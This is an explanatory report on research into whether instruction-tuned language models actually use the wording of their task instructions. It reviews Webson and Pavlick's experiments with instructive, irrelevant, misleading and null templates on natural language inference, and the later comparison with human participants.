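# Do instruction-tuned language models use their task instructions, and do incoherent instructions work as well?

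## What does it mean for a model to ignore its instructions, and how can that be tested?

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-predicting program that its developers have trained further to do what a written request describes, such as translating a sentence, saying whether a review is favourable, or answering a question about a passage. Most people who use a chatbot use such a model, and they assume that the wording of their request determines the response. Since 2021, researchers have tested that assumption by replacing the request with an unrelated sentence, describing the wrong task, or deleting the request altogether, and then measuring how far the model's score drops. It often drops surprisingly little. It is hard to say whether that means the models ignore their instructions, and the answer depends on how developers train the models and how testers score them.

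### From predicting text to following requests

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In pretraining, developers run the model over billions of tokens, mostly from web pages. Whenever it predicts badly, they adjust its weights, the trained numbers inside the network, to make the word that really followed more probable. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. The textbook gives an example from early work with GPT in which a user typed "Translate to French: The small dog" and the model continued with "The small dog crossed the road", which is a plausible continuation of the text but not a translation.

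The usual remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers gather many tasks, put a written instruction with each input, and train the model to predict the correct response. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a model this way that had 137 billion parameters (the trained numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). They used more than 60 datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and called the result FLAN. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built a smaller model, T0, in versions of 3 and 11 billion parameters, using prompts from 36 volunteers.

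The two papers differ on what the training achieves. Wei and colleagues expected that a model tuned this way would learn to follow instructions in general, including those for tasks it had not been trained on. Sanh and colleagues called something close to this the leading hypothesis but declined to endorse it. They claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks at once, and that such training helps with new tasks. The training could help with new tasks without teaching the model to follow instructions in general.

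To test how a tuned model handles a new task, testers have to make sure the task is new to the model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that one large collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, contains 25 datasets on whether one text implies another, so withholding only one of them from training would prove little. Testers therefore withhold all the datasets for that type of task. When Wei and colleagues tested implication, they also withheld paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar.

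### One task as the model receives it

That implication task, natural language inference (NLI), appears in much of the research on instructions. It asks whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, chose it because the makers of T0 had kept all NLI data out of its training. Here is a pair from a standard NLI dataset, Recognizing Textual Entailment, set in one of their templates:

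| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Input (premise) | No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet. |
| Instruction | Are we justified in saying that "…"? |
| Input (hypothesis), in the gap | Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq. |
| Target words | "yes" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "no" if it does not |

The model receives the premise, the question and the hypothesis as one continuous text. The template is the wording that stays the same for every pair of sentences the tester inserts. The target words are the words whose probability the tester reads as the answer, and the model does not see them unless the template lists them. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), called the template a "pattern" and the target words a "verbalizer", and some papers still use those names.

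The correct answer here is "no". In many experiments, the tester looks up the probability of "yes" and of "no" as the next word and takes the more probable word as the model's answer. This is called rank classification. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.05 and "The" 0.30. The tester records "no" and marks the item correct, although the model would most likely have started with "The" if it had generated the answer itself.

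### Two kinds of few-shot test

In a zero-shot test, the model sees no labelled examples of the task. In a few-shot test, it gets a few, but papers use "few-shot" in two different senses.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, uses "few-shot" to mean putting solved examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt before the unsolved case, without changing the model's weights. The paper contrasts this with fine-tuning, which changes the weights using labelled examples, typically thousands or more. Other researchers also use "few-shot" for fine-tuning on very few examples. Webson and Pavlick use both methods, fine-tuning their smaller models on between 4 and 256 examples and putting the examples in the prompt for GPT-3.

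If a tester updates a model's weights on 64 labelled pairs, the model can learn the task from the pairs alone, and the instruction in the template may become little more than a constant marker. Such an experiment measures whether a good instruction speeds up learning. Examples in the prompt do not change the weights, but they can also make an instruction redundant because, according to Jurafsky and Martin, their main benefit is to show the task and the form of the answer.

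A zero-shot test is cleaner because the model has only the instruction and the input to go on. However, the model may have seen similar tasks in training. Sanh and colleagues observe that the web contains many ready-made exercises, such as pages of trivia questions with answers, and Brown and colleagues leave open whether their model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it has seen before.

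### Changing the instruction and nothing else

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, write M(I, x) = y for a model M that takes an instruction I and an input x and should return the answer y. To test whether the model uses the instruction, one varies only I and keeps the model, the inputs and the correct answers fixed. If A(I) is the share of inputs on which the output matches y, the experiment compares A(I) for a good instruction with A(I′) for a replacement.

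The instruction, I, covers different things in different papers. Mishra and colleagues include the definition of the task, worked examples and a list of things to avoid. Webson and Pavlick count only the text that describes the task. A finding that instructions are useful in the first, wider sense therefore need not contradict a finding that they are nearly useless in the narrower one. People who ask whether models use their instructions usually mean the narrower sense.

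The replacement I′ can take several forms. Webson and Pavlick call a template instructive if it describes the right task, irrelevant if it contains a sentence about something else, misleading if it describes a different task, and null if it adds no text. A model shows insensitivity to meaning if A(I) and A(I′) are nearly equal even though I′ changes or removes the instruction's content. It shows sensitivity to wording if its scores differ widely between two instructions that mean the same thing.

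A model can be too sensitive to the wording of its instructions while largely ignoring their meaning. Its output might depend on a quotation mark or on word order, and hardly at all on what the words ask for. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), sensitivity to wording is well documented, and ordinary instruction tuning leaves it largely intact. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) studies robot models that turn spoken-style commands into movements. It agrees with an earlier benchmark that much of the apparent robustness to altered commands comes from models disregarding the command. A score that stays steady when instructions are altered is therefore not necessarily a good sign.

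### An invented example

In a hypothetical test of 100 yes/no items, the correct answer is "yes" for 50 and "no" for the other 50. A model gets 80 right with a good instruction and 78 right when an irrelevant sentence replaces it.

On 100 items, chance alone can shift a score by several points, so the two instructions may differ in effect even if their scores are close. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95 per cent interval for the gap that runs from about 9 points in favour of the irrelevant sentence to about 13 in favour of the good instruction. Webson and Pavlick concede the general point that failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, and they base their argument on how small the gaps are.

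Even if a larger test confirms the two-point gap, the result will fit two different kinds of model. One never uses the instruction. The other uses an instruction when it has one, but relies on task cues when it gets an irrelevant sentence about soup instead. Task cues are anything else that indicates what the task is, such as two sentences side by side, a question mark, or a list of permitted answers. Both models score about 78 with the irrelevant sentence, so more data from this comparison can't distinguish them.

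A conflicting instruction, which requires a different answer from the usual one, can test whether a model ignores its instructions. For example, the tester can tell the model to answer "no" when the first sentence implies the second and "yes" when it does not. The tester then scores the outputs against both the usual labels and the labels the instruction calls for. Because there are only two possible answers, each output is correct under exactly one set of labels. Suppose the model scored about 80% with the usual instruction. If it ignores the conflicting instruction, it will still score about 80% against the usual labels and about 20% against the instructed ones. If it follows the instruction and does the task equally well, those scores will be reversed.

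Real results may be ambiguous. A model that followed the reversed instruction on half the items would score 50 against both the original and the reversed answers, but so would a model that was confused by the instruction and guessed. A model that scored 80 against the original answers and 20 against the reversed ones may still have been affected by the instruction, because reversing an answer is an extra step that it might fail to carry out. Still, ignoring a reversed instruction and obeying it should produce opposite scores, which is not true of an irrelevant sentence.

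### What else could explain a null result

When a model does about as well with a corrupted instruction as with a good one, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true at once.

- The model ignores the instruction. In its complete form this makes a sharp prediction, as Webson and Pavlick note: if the text in the template has no influence, all kinds of template should score alike. A consistent gap between any two kinds rules it out. A partial form, in which the model responds to punctuation or length but not to content, survives that check and needs a conflicting instruction to expose it.

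- The model infers the task from cues. How plausible this is depends on the task. Two adjacent sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" narrow things down considerably, whereas a lone English sentence could be there for translation, summary or a judgement of its tone. Wei and colleagues recognised this in one of their own experiments. They had tuned a model on bare inputs and outputs, but still gave it written instructions at test time, because without them it could not have known which task to perform. A tester can weaken this explanation by picking tasks whose inputs reveal little, or by removing the answer options.

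- The task is too hard for any instruction to help. A model that cannot tell whether one sentence implies another will score about 50 on the 100 items whatever the template contains. Webson and Pavlick call this a lack of competence and worry about it chiefly for models without instruction tuning, tested zero-shot. The check is to compare the good instruction's score with the majority-label baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. That baseline is 50 here, but it would be 70 on a set where 70 of the answers were "no". Only a score well above it leaves room for a bad instruction to do damage.

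- The metric hides the difference. Rank classification looks at two words and discards the rest, so a model could respond to an irrelevant template by preparing to write about soup and still lose no marks. The choice of words matters as well. Wei and colleagues point out that the many ways of saying "yes" share out its probability among them, and Webson and Pavlick found cases in which GPT-3 ranked "yes" above "no" but "Yes" below "No". Totals conceal things too. Scores of 80 and 78 are compatible with the model getting 22 items right only under the good instruction and 20 others right only under the irrelevant sentence, in which case the change of instruction altered 42 of the 100 answers.

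## Do models do as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions?

Webson and Pavlick compared good and bad instructions for natural language inference to test a popular explanation of why prompts help. Many researchers assumed that the written part of a prompt helps a language model in the same way that a task description helps a person. A person who had to answer 0 or 1 to pairs of sentences, guided only by a reward for each correct answer, would need many tries to work out the task. A one-line description would make most of those tries unnecessary. If the researchers are right, a model should learn faster with a description of the task than with a description of some other task, an irrelevant remark, or no text at all.

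In most comparisons with labelled examples, an irrelevant remark worked about as well as a proper task description. Without examples, the largest instruction-tuned models did much worse with the irrelevant remark than with the description. The study's implications for instructions depend largely on how one weighs these two results.

### Thirty-one templates and eight models

The templates fall into five categories:

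| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | Given [premise] Should we assume that "[hypothesis]" is true? |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | [premise] Can that be paraphrased as: "[hypothesis]"? |
| Extremely misleading | 5 | [premise] Is this a sports news? [hypothesis] |
| Irrelevant | 5 | [premise] Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[hypothesis]"? |
| Null | 6 | [premise] [hypothesis] |

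A moderately misleading template describes a task that resembles inference, such as judging paraphrases or summaries, while an extremely misleading one describes an unrelated task. The other irrelevant sentences are about soup stock, Middle English inflections, the history of geometry and a puzzle from Plato. Only two of the null templates work with every model, because the other four require the model to fill in a blank at the start or in the middle of the text. Webson and Pavlick wrote all the templates before they saw any scores. The target words in this part of the study were always "yes" and "no".

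The sentence pairs come from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) task in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. The scores are accuracies on its 277 validation pairs. Always answering "yes" would score 52.7%, which is the majority-label baseline.

Three of the eight models were instruction-tuned: T0 with 3 billion parameters, and T0 and T0++ with 11 billion each. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, T0++ was trained on 55 datasets and T0 on 39, and the additions included most of SuperGLUE, though not RTE. The other five models had no instruction tuning. Three were versions of T5, the model T0 was made from, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The other two were ALBERT, which has 235 million parameters and predicts missing words anywhere in a text, and GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI already sold versions of GPT-3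 advertised as better at following instructions, but Webson and Pavlick left them out because nobody outside the company knew which tasks those versions had been trained on.

In the few-shot tests, Webson and Pavlick updated the weights of every model except GPT-3. They trained the smaller models on 4 to 256 labelled pairs, using four different draws of examples. They tested the 11-billion-parameter models only with no examples and with 16, because those models needed so much memory. For GPT-3, they put 16 solved pairs in the prompt, about as many as would fit, and ran the test once because of the cost and OpenAI's quotas. Each test pair came with its own set of 16, so GPT-3 received far more than 16 examples over the whole test.

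The way the study chose which version of each model to keep may have narrowed the gaps between templates. According to its code repository, *prompt semantics*, the study trained each model for up to 30 passes over its examples and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. It seems to have used the same validation pairs for the published scores, which would raise every score somewhat and probably raise the most erratic ones the most.

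### Results with a few labelled examples

All eight models have results for 16 examples. The table gives the median accuracy in per cent for each category, and a dagger marks a category that did significantly worse than the instructive one. For the four models with up to 3 billion parameters, the significance tests cover the range from 4 to 256 examples.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Null |
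|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT 235M | no | 67.0 | 67.9 | 60.8† | 63.9 | 57.2† |
| T5 770M | no | 56.7 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 55.4 |
| T5 3B | no | 58.7 | 59.2 | 57.0† | 59.2 | 58.5† |
| T5 11B | no | 66.8 | 64.3 | 59.6† | 59.9† | 55.6† |
| T0 3B | yes | 72.4 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 69.0† | 62.3† |
| T0 11B | yes | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 74.0† | 69.9† |
| T0++ 11B | yes | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6† | 80.5 | 75.1† |
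| GPT-3 175B | no | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50† |

No model did significantly worse with irrelevant templates than with instructive ones. T0 3B's median scores with the two kinds of template stayed within a point of each other from 8 to 128 examples, and ALBERT did slightly better with irrelevant templates up to 32 examples. Webson and Pavlick say there was "no practical difference" for any model, which slightly overstates the result. After 128 examples, T5 3B scored 80.0% with instructive templates and 74.7% with irrelevant ones, and GPT-3's gap in the table is 4.3 points. Scores in this study vary so much between templates that a gap of that size can be real without being statistically significant.

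The misleading templates produced no consistent pattern across models. T0 did worse with questions on topics such as sports news, ALBERT and T5 3B did worse with questions about paraphrase and word overlap, and T5 11B did about the same with both. Webson and Pavlick write that every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two misleading kinds, but their significance table doesn't support this for T5 770M or GPT-3.

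Instruction tuning made the 11-billion-parameter model more accurate and less sensitive to the content of its instructions. When the template described a related but wrong task, T5 11B lost about 7 points, while the instruction-tuned T0 11B lost none. Webson and Pavlick call T0 "somewhat too robust" for this reason.

Null templates did worst almost everywhere, but punctuation accounts for part of the gap between them and irrelevant templates. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and follow it with a question mark, which turns it into something one could answer "yes" or "no" even though the text before it is irrelevant. When Webson and Pavlick removed those marks, ALBERT and T0 3B did much worse with irrelevant templates and no worse with instructive ones. T5 3B did as well as before with irrelevant templates and better with instructive ones. The order of the parts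 also matters. After 32 examples, ALBERT learned about as fast with two of the null templates as with the average instructive one, and much more slowly with other null templates. The second-best null template put the blank for the answer first, then the hypothesis, then the premise, and swapping the hypothesis and premise made it the worst.

### Results with no examples

With no examples, the five models without instruction tuning scored barely above chance, so they can't show whether the instruction's content matters. For GPT-3, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports about 53% on nine of ten ordinary wordings of the RTE question. That leaves the three T0 models. Webson and Pavlick list the score of every template, which gives these medians:

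| Model | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 3B | 64.8 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 62.3† |
| T0 11B | 76.0 | 63.2† | 71.8 | 63.2† | 63.9† |
| T0++ 11B | 82.3 | 50.9† | 73.3† | 65.0† | 62.3† |

T0++ was the only model in the study to do significantly better with instructive templates than with every other category. T0 3B hardly distinguished them from misleading ones. It did lose almost 8 points with irrelevant templates, and the missing dagger in that cell reflects how few scores there are: five irrelevant templates, ranging from 55.2% to 67.5%, against ten instructive ones. (The two null scores printed for T0++ match those for T0 3B to the fourth decimal place, so one pair may be a copying error.)

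T0 11B and T0++ have the same number of parameters but different training data, so the additional datasets presumably made T0++ more responsive to the instructions in the template. It is less clear that they taught it to follow instructions in general. They include BoolQ, a SuperGLUE dataset of passages each followed by a yes/no question, and most of the instructive templates turn an RTE pair into something very similar. T0++ may therefore have learned to handle this format rather than to follow instructions in general, and nobody has distinguished between the two explanations.

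In one of Webson and Pavlick's templates, the question "Is this grammatically correct?" comes between the premise and the hypothesis. T0++ scored 77.6% with this template (215 pairs right) and 77.3% (214 pairs) with the proper question, "Are we justified in saying that…?" Experts wrote the RTE sentences and all of them are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question literally would say "yes" every time and score 52.7%.

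The two scores match partly by luck, because the grammar question scored highest of the five extremely misleading templates and "Are we justified in saying that…?" scored lowest of the ten instructive ones, the best of which reached 86.6%. Even so, T0++ scored 25 points higher with the grammar question than it would have by answering it literally. On that template, it was evidently judging inference, or something that correlates well with it.

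On other templates, it is hard to know what T0++ was doing. When asked whether the text was French, it scored 48.4%. The text was English, and a model that correctly answered "no" to every pair would score 47.3%, so T0++ may have answered the irrelevant question almost perfectly, or it may have been guessing. T0 11B scored 52.7% on the same template, which it could have reached by answering "yes" to every pair or by guessing.

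A model can also score fairly well by obeying a moderately misleading template. One author labelled 30 of the training pairs by hand and found 17 in which the premise implies the hypothesis, between 5 and 8 in which the hypothesis would pass as a summary, and one paraphrase. If the summaries are all among those 17, a model that said "yes" only to good summaries would be right on 18 to 21 of the 30 pairs, or 60 to 70%. T0++ scored 69.7% with the summary template, about what it would score by obeying. With the paraphrase template, an obedient model would score only about 47%, but T0++ scored 76.2%. Thirty pairs are too few for precise figures, but the comparison suggests that some misleading templates give much better evidence than others about whether models follow their instructions.

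Scores also varied among the irrelevant templates. T0++ scored about 50% after the sentences on zoning, geometry and soup stock, but 72.2% after a complaint about Middle English inflections and 67.2% after the puzzle from Plato. The same two sentences did best with both sizes of T0, for no obvious reason. In a later experiment by Webson and Pavlick, people given the sentence about inflections did at least as well as T0++, although the two researchers had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% on such a task after reading it.

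### Changing the answer words instead

In a second experiment, Webson and Pavlick varied the target words. They used 13 pairs: "yes"/"no", six pairs with a similar meaning such as "true"/"false" and "agree"/"disagree", three arbitrary pairs such as "cat"/"dog", and three reversed pairs, such as "no" for an implied hypothesis and "yes" for one that is not. Together with the templates, these made over 390 combinations. They tested ALBERT and T0 3B, updating the weights of both on labelled examples.

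The target words mattered more than anything in the templates. With 32 examples and its best instructive template, ALBERT had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher with "yes"/"no" as the target words than with "no"/"yes". Its best and worst categories of template were less than 10 points apart with the same number of examples. Near-synonyms of "yes" and "no" were also slower to learn, and the gap closed only at 256 examples. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the template often made performance worse.

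Misleading templates with natural answers often beat good templates with arbitrary ones. T0 3B learned inference much faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?", answered "yes" or "no", than from "Based on the previous passage, is it true that…?", answered "cat" or "dog". Webson and Pavlick conclude that the choice of answer words overrides the meaning of the template. They add that people learn arbitrary pairings quickly, citing an experiment in which adults learned to choose one shape for the larger of two quantities and another for the smaller, reaching 60% accuracy in 18 trials. With arbitrary answer words, the models often struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples.

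The "cat"/"dog" result is also consistent with a model that understands the question. The template doesn't mention cats or dogs, so the proper answer to "is it true that…?" is still "yes" or "no". A model that understood the question would have to learn from the examples to give a senseless reply, and the better it understood, the more it might have to unlearn. The same goes for the reversed pairs, where the examples teach wrong answers to a clear question. A fairer test would explain the code in the instruction, for example by telling the model to write "cat" if the second sentence follows from the first. The slower learning with "agree" and "disagree" is harder to reconcile with understanding, because those words make sense as replies.

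The effect of arbitrary label words also depends on the model. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) prompted models with solved examples that used "Foo" and "Bar" as the answers, without further training. On RTE, Google's PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but scored well above chance at 540 billion, while the largest of OpenAI's Codex models exceeded 80%. When every example in the prompt had the wrong label, the largest base PaLM often followed the examples, scoring only 31% against the true labels across several tasks. Its instruction-tuned counterparts never fell below chance, so they still relied on the usual meaning of the words. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored some of the ability to follow reversed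 labels.

### Do the results show a failure to understand?

Webson and Pavlick argue that someone who understands an instruction will do better with a good one than with a bad one. Because most of these models did not, Webson and Pavlick seriously doubt that the models understand instructions as people do. They consider a significant difference in performance between categories of instruction necessary for understanding, but not proof of it.

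One possible explanation is that the models lack competence at inference. Webson and Pavlick concentrated on few-shot tests because, they say, the models reach good accuracy there. This is true of T0 but not of T5 770M, whose medians after 16 examples were all within 4 points of the 52.7% baseline. A subtler version is that the models never judge inference at all and rely on shortcuts, such as counting shared words. Webson and Pavlick reply that their models did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset built to catch such shortcuts, after training only on RTE. Their preliminary results, shown for ALBERT, also hint that the model uses its instructions. Misleading templates did the most harm on pairs that share many words but where the first sentence does not imply the second. A model that took a question such as "Are there lots of similar words?" at face value would get those pairs wrong.

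The other objection, lack of compliance, is that the models may simply ignore the template. Webson and Pavlick respond that performance differs between template categories, so the models can't be ignoring it completely. They could still be reacting to little besides the quotation marks and question mark, however, and the punctuation test suggests that ALBERT and T0 3B largely do this when the template is irrelevant. The test also shows that the words of a good instruction have some effect, since neither model needed the punctuation when given one. Webson and Pavlick suspect that wording and punctuation interact with features of the sentence pairs in some complicated way, and that a prompt's meaning might influence what a model learns even if the model doesn't use it as an instruction.

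Neither reply deals with the largest difficulty, which is that fine-tuning on labelled examples teaches the task with or without a good instruction. The results for T0++ show how much difference this makes. With no examples, its median was 31.4 points lower with irrelevant templates than with instructive ones. After training on 16 examples, the difference was half a point. For T0 11B it shrank from 12.8 points to less than half a point. The templates were the same in both tests, so the near-tie after training can't be evidence that these models are unable to use a good instruction. (Some of the gap without examples may come from the irrelevant sentence distracting the model, since T0++ seems to have done better with no text than with a remark about zoning.)

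Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, found that fine-tuned models can often do without a template. They updated all the weights of ALBERT and RoBERTa, two small models that had not been instruction-tuned, on 16 examples per label. On RTE, removing the template (using a "null template") lowered ALBERT's score by about 2 points (61.4% to 59.2%) and RoBERTa's by 14 (68.8% to 54.6%). When they updated only about 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters, it scored slightly higher with the null template (65.4%) than with a template (64.9%). Across eight datasets, null templates were usually competitive with handwritten ones. Logan and colleagues concluded that engineers who fine-tune can stop worrying about wording, which is extremely important only when the model is not fine-tuned. *Clinical information extraction for Low-resource languages with Few-shot learning*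 (2024) found that removing the template from a fine-tuned German model lowered its score on medical text by one point after 50 examples (85.6% to 84.6%) and made no difference after 100.

The few-shot results count against the claim Webson and Pavlick tested, that a good instruction speeds up learning from examples. After only 4 examples, T0 3B averaged 66.8% with instructive templates and 67.0% with irrelevant ones, and ALBERT did better with the irrelevant ones. These results are much weaker evidence about a model that has only an instruction to go on, which is how most people use a chatbot. GPT-3 comes closer to this case because its weights did not change, but it was given 16 solved examples and had not been instruction-tuned. For instruction-tuned models working from the instruction alone, the evidence is limited to three closely related models, each tested with 27 templates, and the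 model with the most training data was by far the best at distinguishing good instructions from bad.

### One task

These figures all come from one natural language inference dataset. Webson and Pavlick report similar patterns on ANLI, a harder inference dataset, and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the model has to say whether a pronoun refers to a particular person or thing. The Winograd result is not very informative. T0's accuracy did not differ significantly between proper questions such as "Does [pronoun] refer to [name]?" and misleading ones such as "Did [pronoun] marry [name]?". But five of the eight misleading questions gave exactly the same accuracy, 63.46%, which suggests that T0 gave every item the same answer. If that answer was "no", T0 may well have been answering the marriage question as written. Even with the proper questions, T0 scored between 54% and 67%, so it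 could hardly do the task.

The inference task may also be unusually easy to guess from the form of the input. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that it may be a more natural "default" than judging sentiment or paraphrase.

Other tasks have given different results. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that removing the instructions lowered accuracy by as much as 10.8 points when the options had Roman numerals. Those instructions were about how to label the answer, so the result shows only that models use that kind of information. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found nearly the opposite of what Webson and Pavlick saw with the grammar question. It gave five code-writing models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and GLM-5, instructions that blamed a bug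 on the wrong cause. They did worse than when they were given a correct diagnosis or had to find the cause themselves. When asked separately, the models mostly recognised that the diagnosis was wrong, but they followed it anyway.

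## Would people given the same bad instructions do any differently?

Webson and Pavlick argued that models do not use instructions as people do, but they had not tried their templates on people. They assumed that people would judge inference much worse with an irrelevant or misleading template than with a good one. Two years later, they, Alyssa Loo and Qinan Yu tested that assumption and found it about half right. People given a misleading instruction mostly followed it, and so gave the wrong answer about inference. But people given an irrelevant sentence judged inference nearly as well as those given a proper question.

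### One test question per person

Webson and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 597 responses. They excluded 93 people who finished all five questions in about 33 seconds or less, which left 504. Each person answered "Yes" or "No" to one test item, a pair of sentences set in a template, and then answered four control questions. The researchers kept the test as close to zero-shot as they could by giving participants no solved examples and no feedback on their answers.

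The researchers used 22 of the original templates, lightly edited: 5 instructive, 10 misleading, 5 irrelevant and 2 null. In the original experiments, obeying a misleading template often gave the same answer as judging inference, so for those templates the researchers hand-picked sentence pairs for which the two answers always differed. One item asks whether a passage about the names for male and female rabbits has lots of words in common with "A female rabbit is called a buck". It does, so the literal answer is "Yes", but the passage doesn't imply the sentence, so the inference answer is "No". All answers are scored on inference, so on the misleading items someone who obeys the instructions perfectly scores 0%, and someone who correctly judges inference instead scores 100%.

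Each misleading template came with 5 pairs. Every other template came with 12 easy pairs from RTE and MNLI, a larger inference dataset. Half of those 12 pairs were true implications.

All four models were instruction-tuned, and their weights were not updated for the test. T0++ and Flan-T5, Google's instruction-tuned version of T5, have 11 billion parameters each. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the other two, GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Webson and colleagues note that Flan-T5, unlike T0++, had been trained on inference tasks. They scored these two models by rank classification and the OpenAI models by their actual replies, after a system message that told them to answer only "Yes" or "No".

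### The scores

The table gives the median inference accuracy across the templates in each category, in per cent.

| | Instructive | Misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.1 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| T0++ | 83.3 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 30.0 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

People lost about 2 points when an irrelevant sentence replaced the question. Every model lost more, with drops of 12.5 points for T0++ and GPT-3.5, 21 for GPT-4 and 37.5 for Flan-T5, although Webson and colleagues say that people and models behaved similarly here. Compared with people, the models seem too sensitive to irrelevant text, whereas the original criticism was that they did suspiciously well with it. People's scores also varied less across the irrelevant templates, from 72% to 83%, while T0++ ranged from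 50% to 83%. These figures are rough because a model answered only 12 items per template, and the published medians for the models seem to cover only four of the five irrelevant templates.

People and most of the models responded differently to the misleading templates. When asked whether the passage had the same meaning as the second sentence, people scored 0% on inference, which means that they all answered the question as written. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on the same items, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. People did not always follow the instructions so closely, and they scored 77% on another misleading template. However, only about 13 people saw each of these templates, so a few individuals could change a score considerably.

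Webson and colleagues conclude that T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tend to judge inference whatever the instruction asks. The item counts clearly support this only for Flan-T5. Summing the scores for individual templates across the 50 misleading items gives 38 inference answers for Flan-T5, 29 for T0++, 26 for GPT-3.5 and 19 for GPT-4. Flipping a coin would give 25 on average, and almost always between 18 and 32. Flan-T5, the model that had trained on inference, was therefore the only one that clearly judged inference despite the instructions. T0++ and GPT-3.5 did not reliably follow the instructions, but they may have been guessing or doing a bit of both tasks. In an earlier draft, which covered only T0++ and Flan-T5, Webson and colleagues likewise found a statistically significant difference on misleading templates between people and Flan-T5, but not between people and T0++.

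GPT-4 scored 0% on four misleading templates and 100% on two. It may have followed some instructions and not others, but a habit of saying "Yes" could also produce part of this pattern. For most of these templates, all five pairs had the same literal answer. A model that always said "Yes" would score 0% with the grammar question and 100% with the question about whether the pair had the same meaning, even if it ignored both questions. A habit of saying "Yes" can't explain the results for people, who scored 50% or less on nine of the ten templates, including some where the literal answer was always "Yes" and some where it was always "No".

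### Were the participants paying attention?

Two of the four control questions asked for a literal judgement, such as whether a text was about sport, and the other two asked about inference with a proper instruction. Webson and colleagues kept everyone in the main results regardless of how they answered these questions, then recalculated the medians for those who had done well on them.

| People included | Number | Instructive | Misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
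|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including the fastest | 597 | 71.8 | 36.6 | 72.7 | 68.1 |
| Main results | 504 | 78.1 | 26.8 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| Both inference controls right | 384 | 79.2 | 28.6 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| Both literal controls right | 238 | 85.7 | 0 | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| All four controls right | 186 | 90.9 | 0 | 88.9 | 63.3 |

Fewer than half of the 504 participants got both literal questions right, although the researchers had chosen easy ones. Participants earned 50 cents plus 10 cents per correct answer, and at least at that pay, human instruction-following is a noisy standard for judging a model.

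The 0% for misleading templates in the last two rows is unsurprising, because those rows include only people selected for answering literal questions literally, and they would be expected to do the same on the test item. The irrelevant column is more informative. Even the 186 most careful participants, who take instructions literally, judged inference almost as well after a remark about zoning or soup stock as after a real question.

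The same people did much worse with null templates (63.3%). This may be because the null templates lacked the quotation marks and question mark of the irrelevant templates. Some models in the original study also did worse without these marks. With only two null templates, it's hard to be sure.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions test different things

A person shown two sentences with a remark about zoning between them, and asked to answer "Yes" or "No", has no instruction to follow. They have to guess the task, and a sensible guess is that they should judge whether the first sentence supports the second. A model that makes the same guess is not ignoring an instruction. Webson and colleagues therefore withdraw the earlier argument that good performance with irrelevant prompts is evidence against a model understanding its instructions.

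A misleading instruction is still unambiguous. "Is the above text French?" has a clear answer, and only the researcher knows that it is the "wrong" question. A model that instead judges whether one text implies another has not answered the question it was given. Webson and colleagues maintain that this is a real failing, and the human results support them.

The human baseline weakens only half of the original argument. A good score with an irrelevant sentence no longer shows that a model is unlike a person, but it doesn't show that the model reads instructions either. The baseline doesn't answer the other half, which concerns misleading templates. The argument now depends more on those templates, where the original study was weakest.

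### What people thought the experimenters wanted

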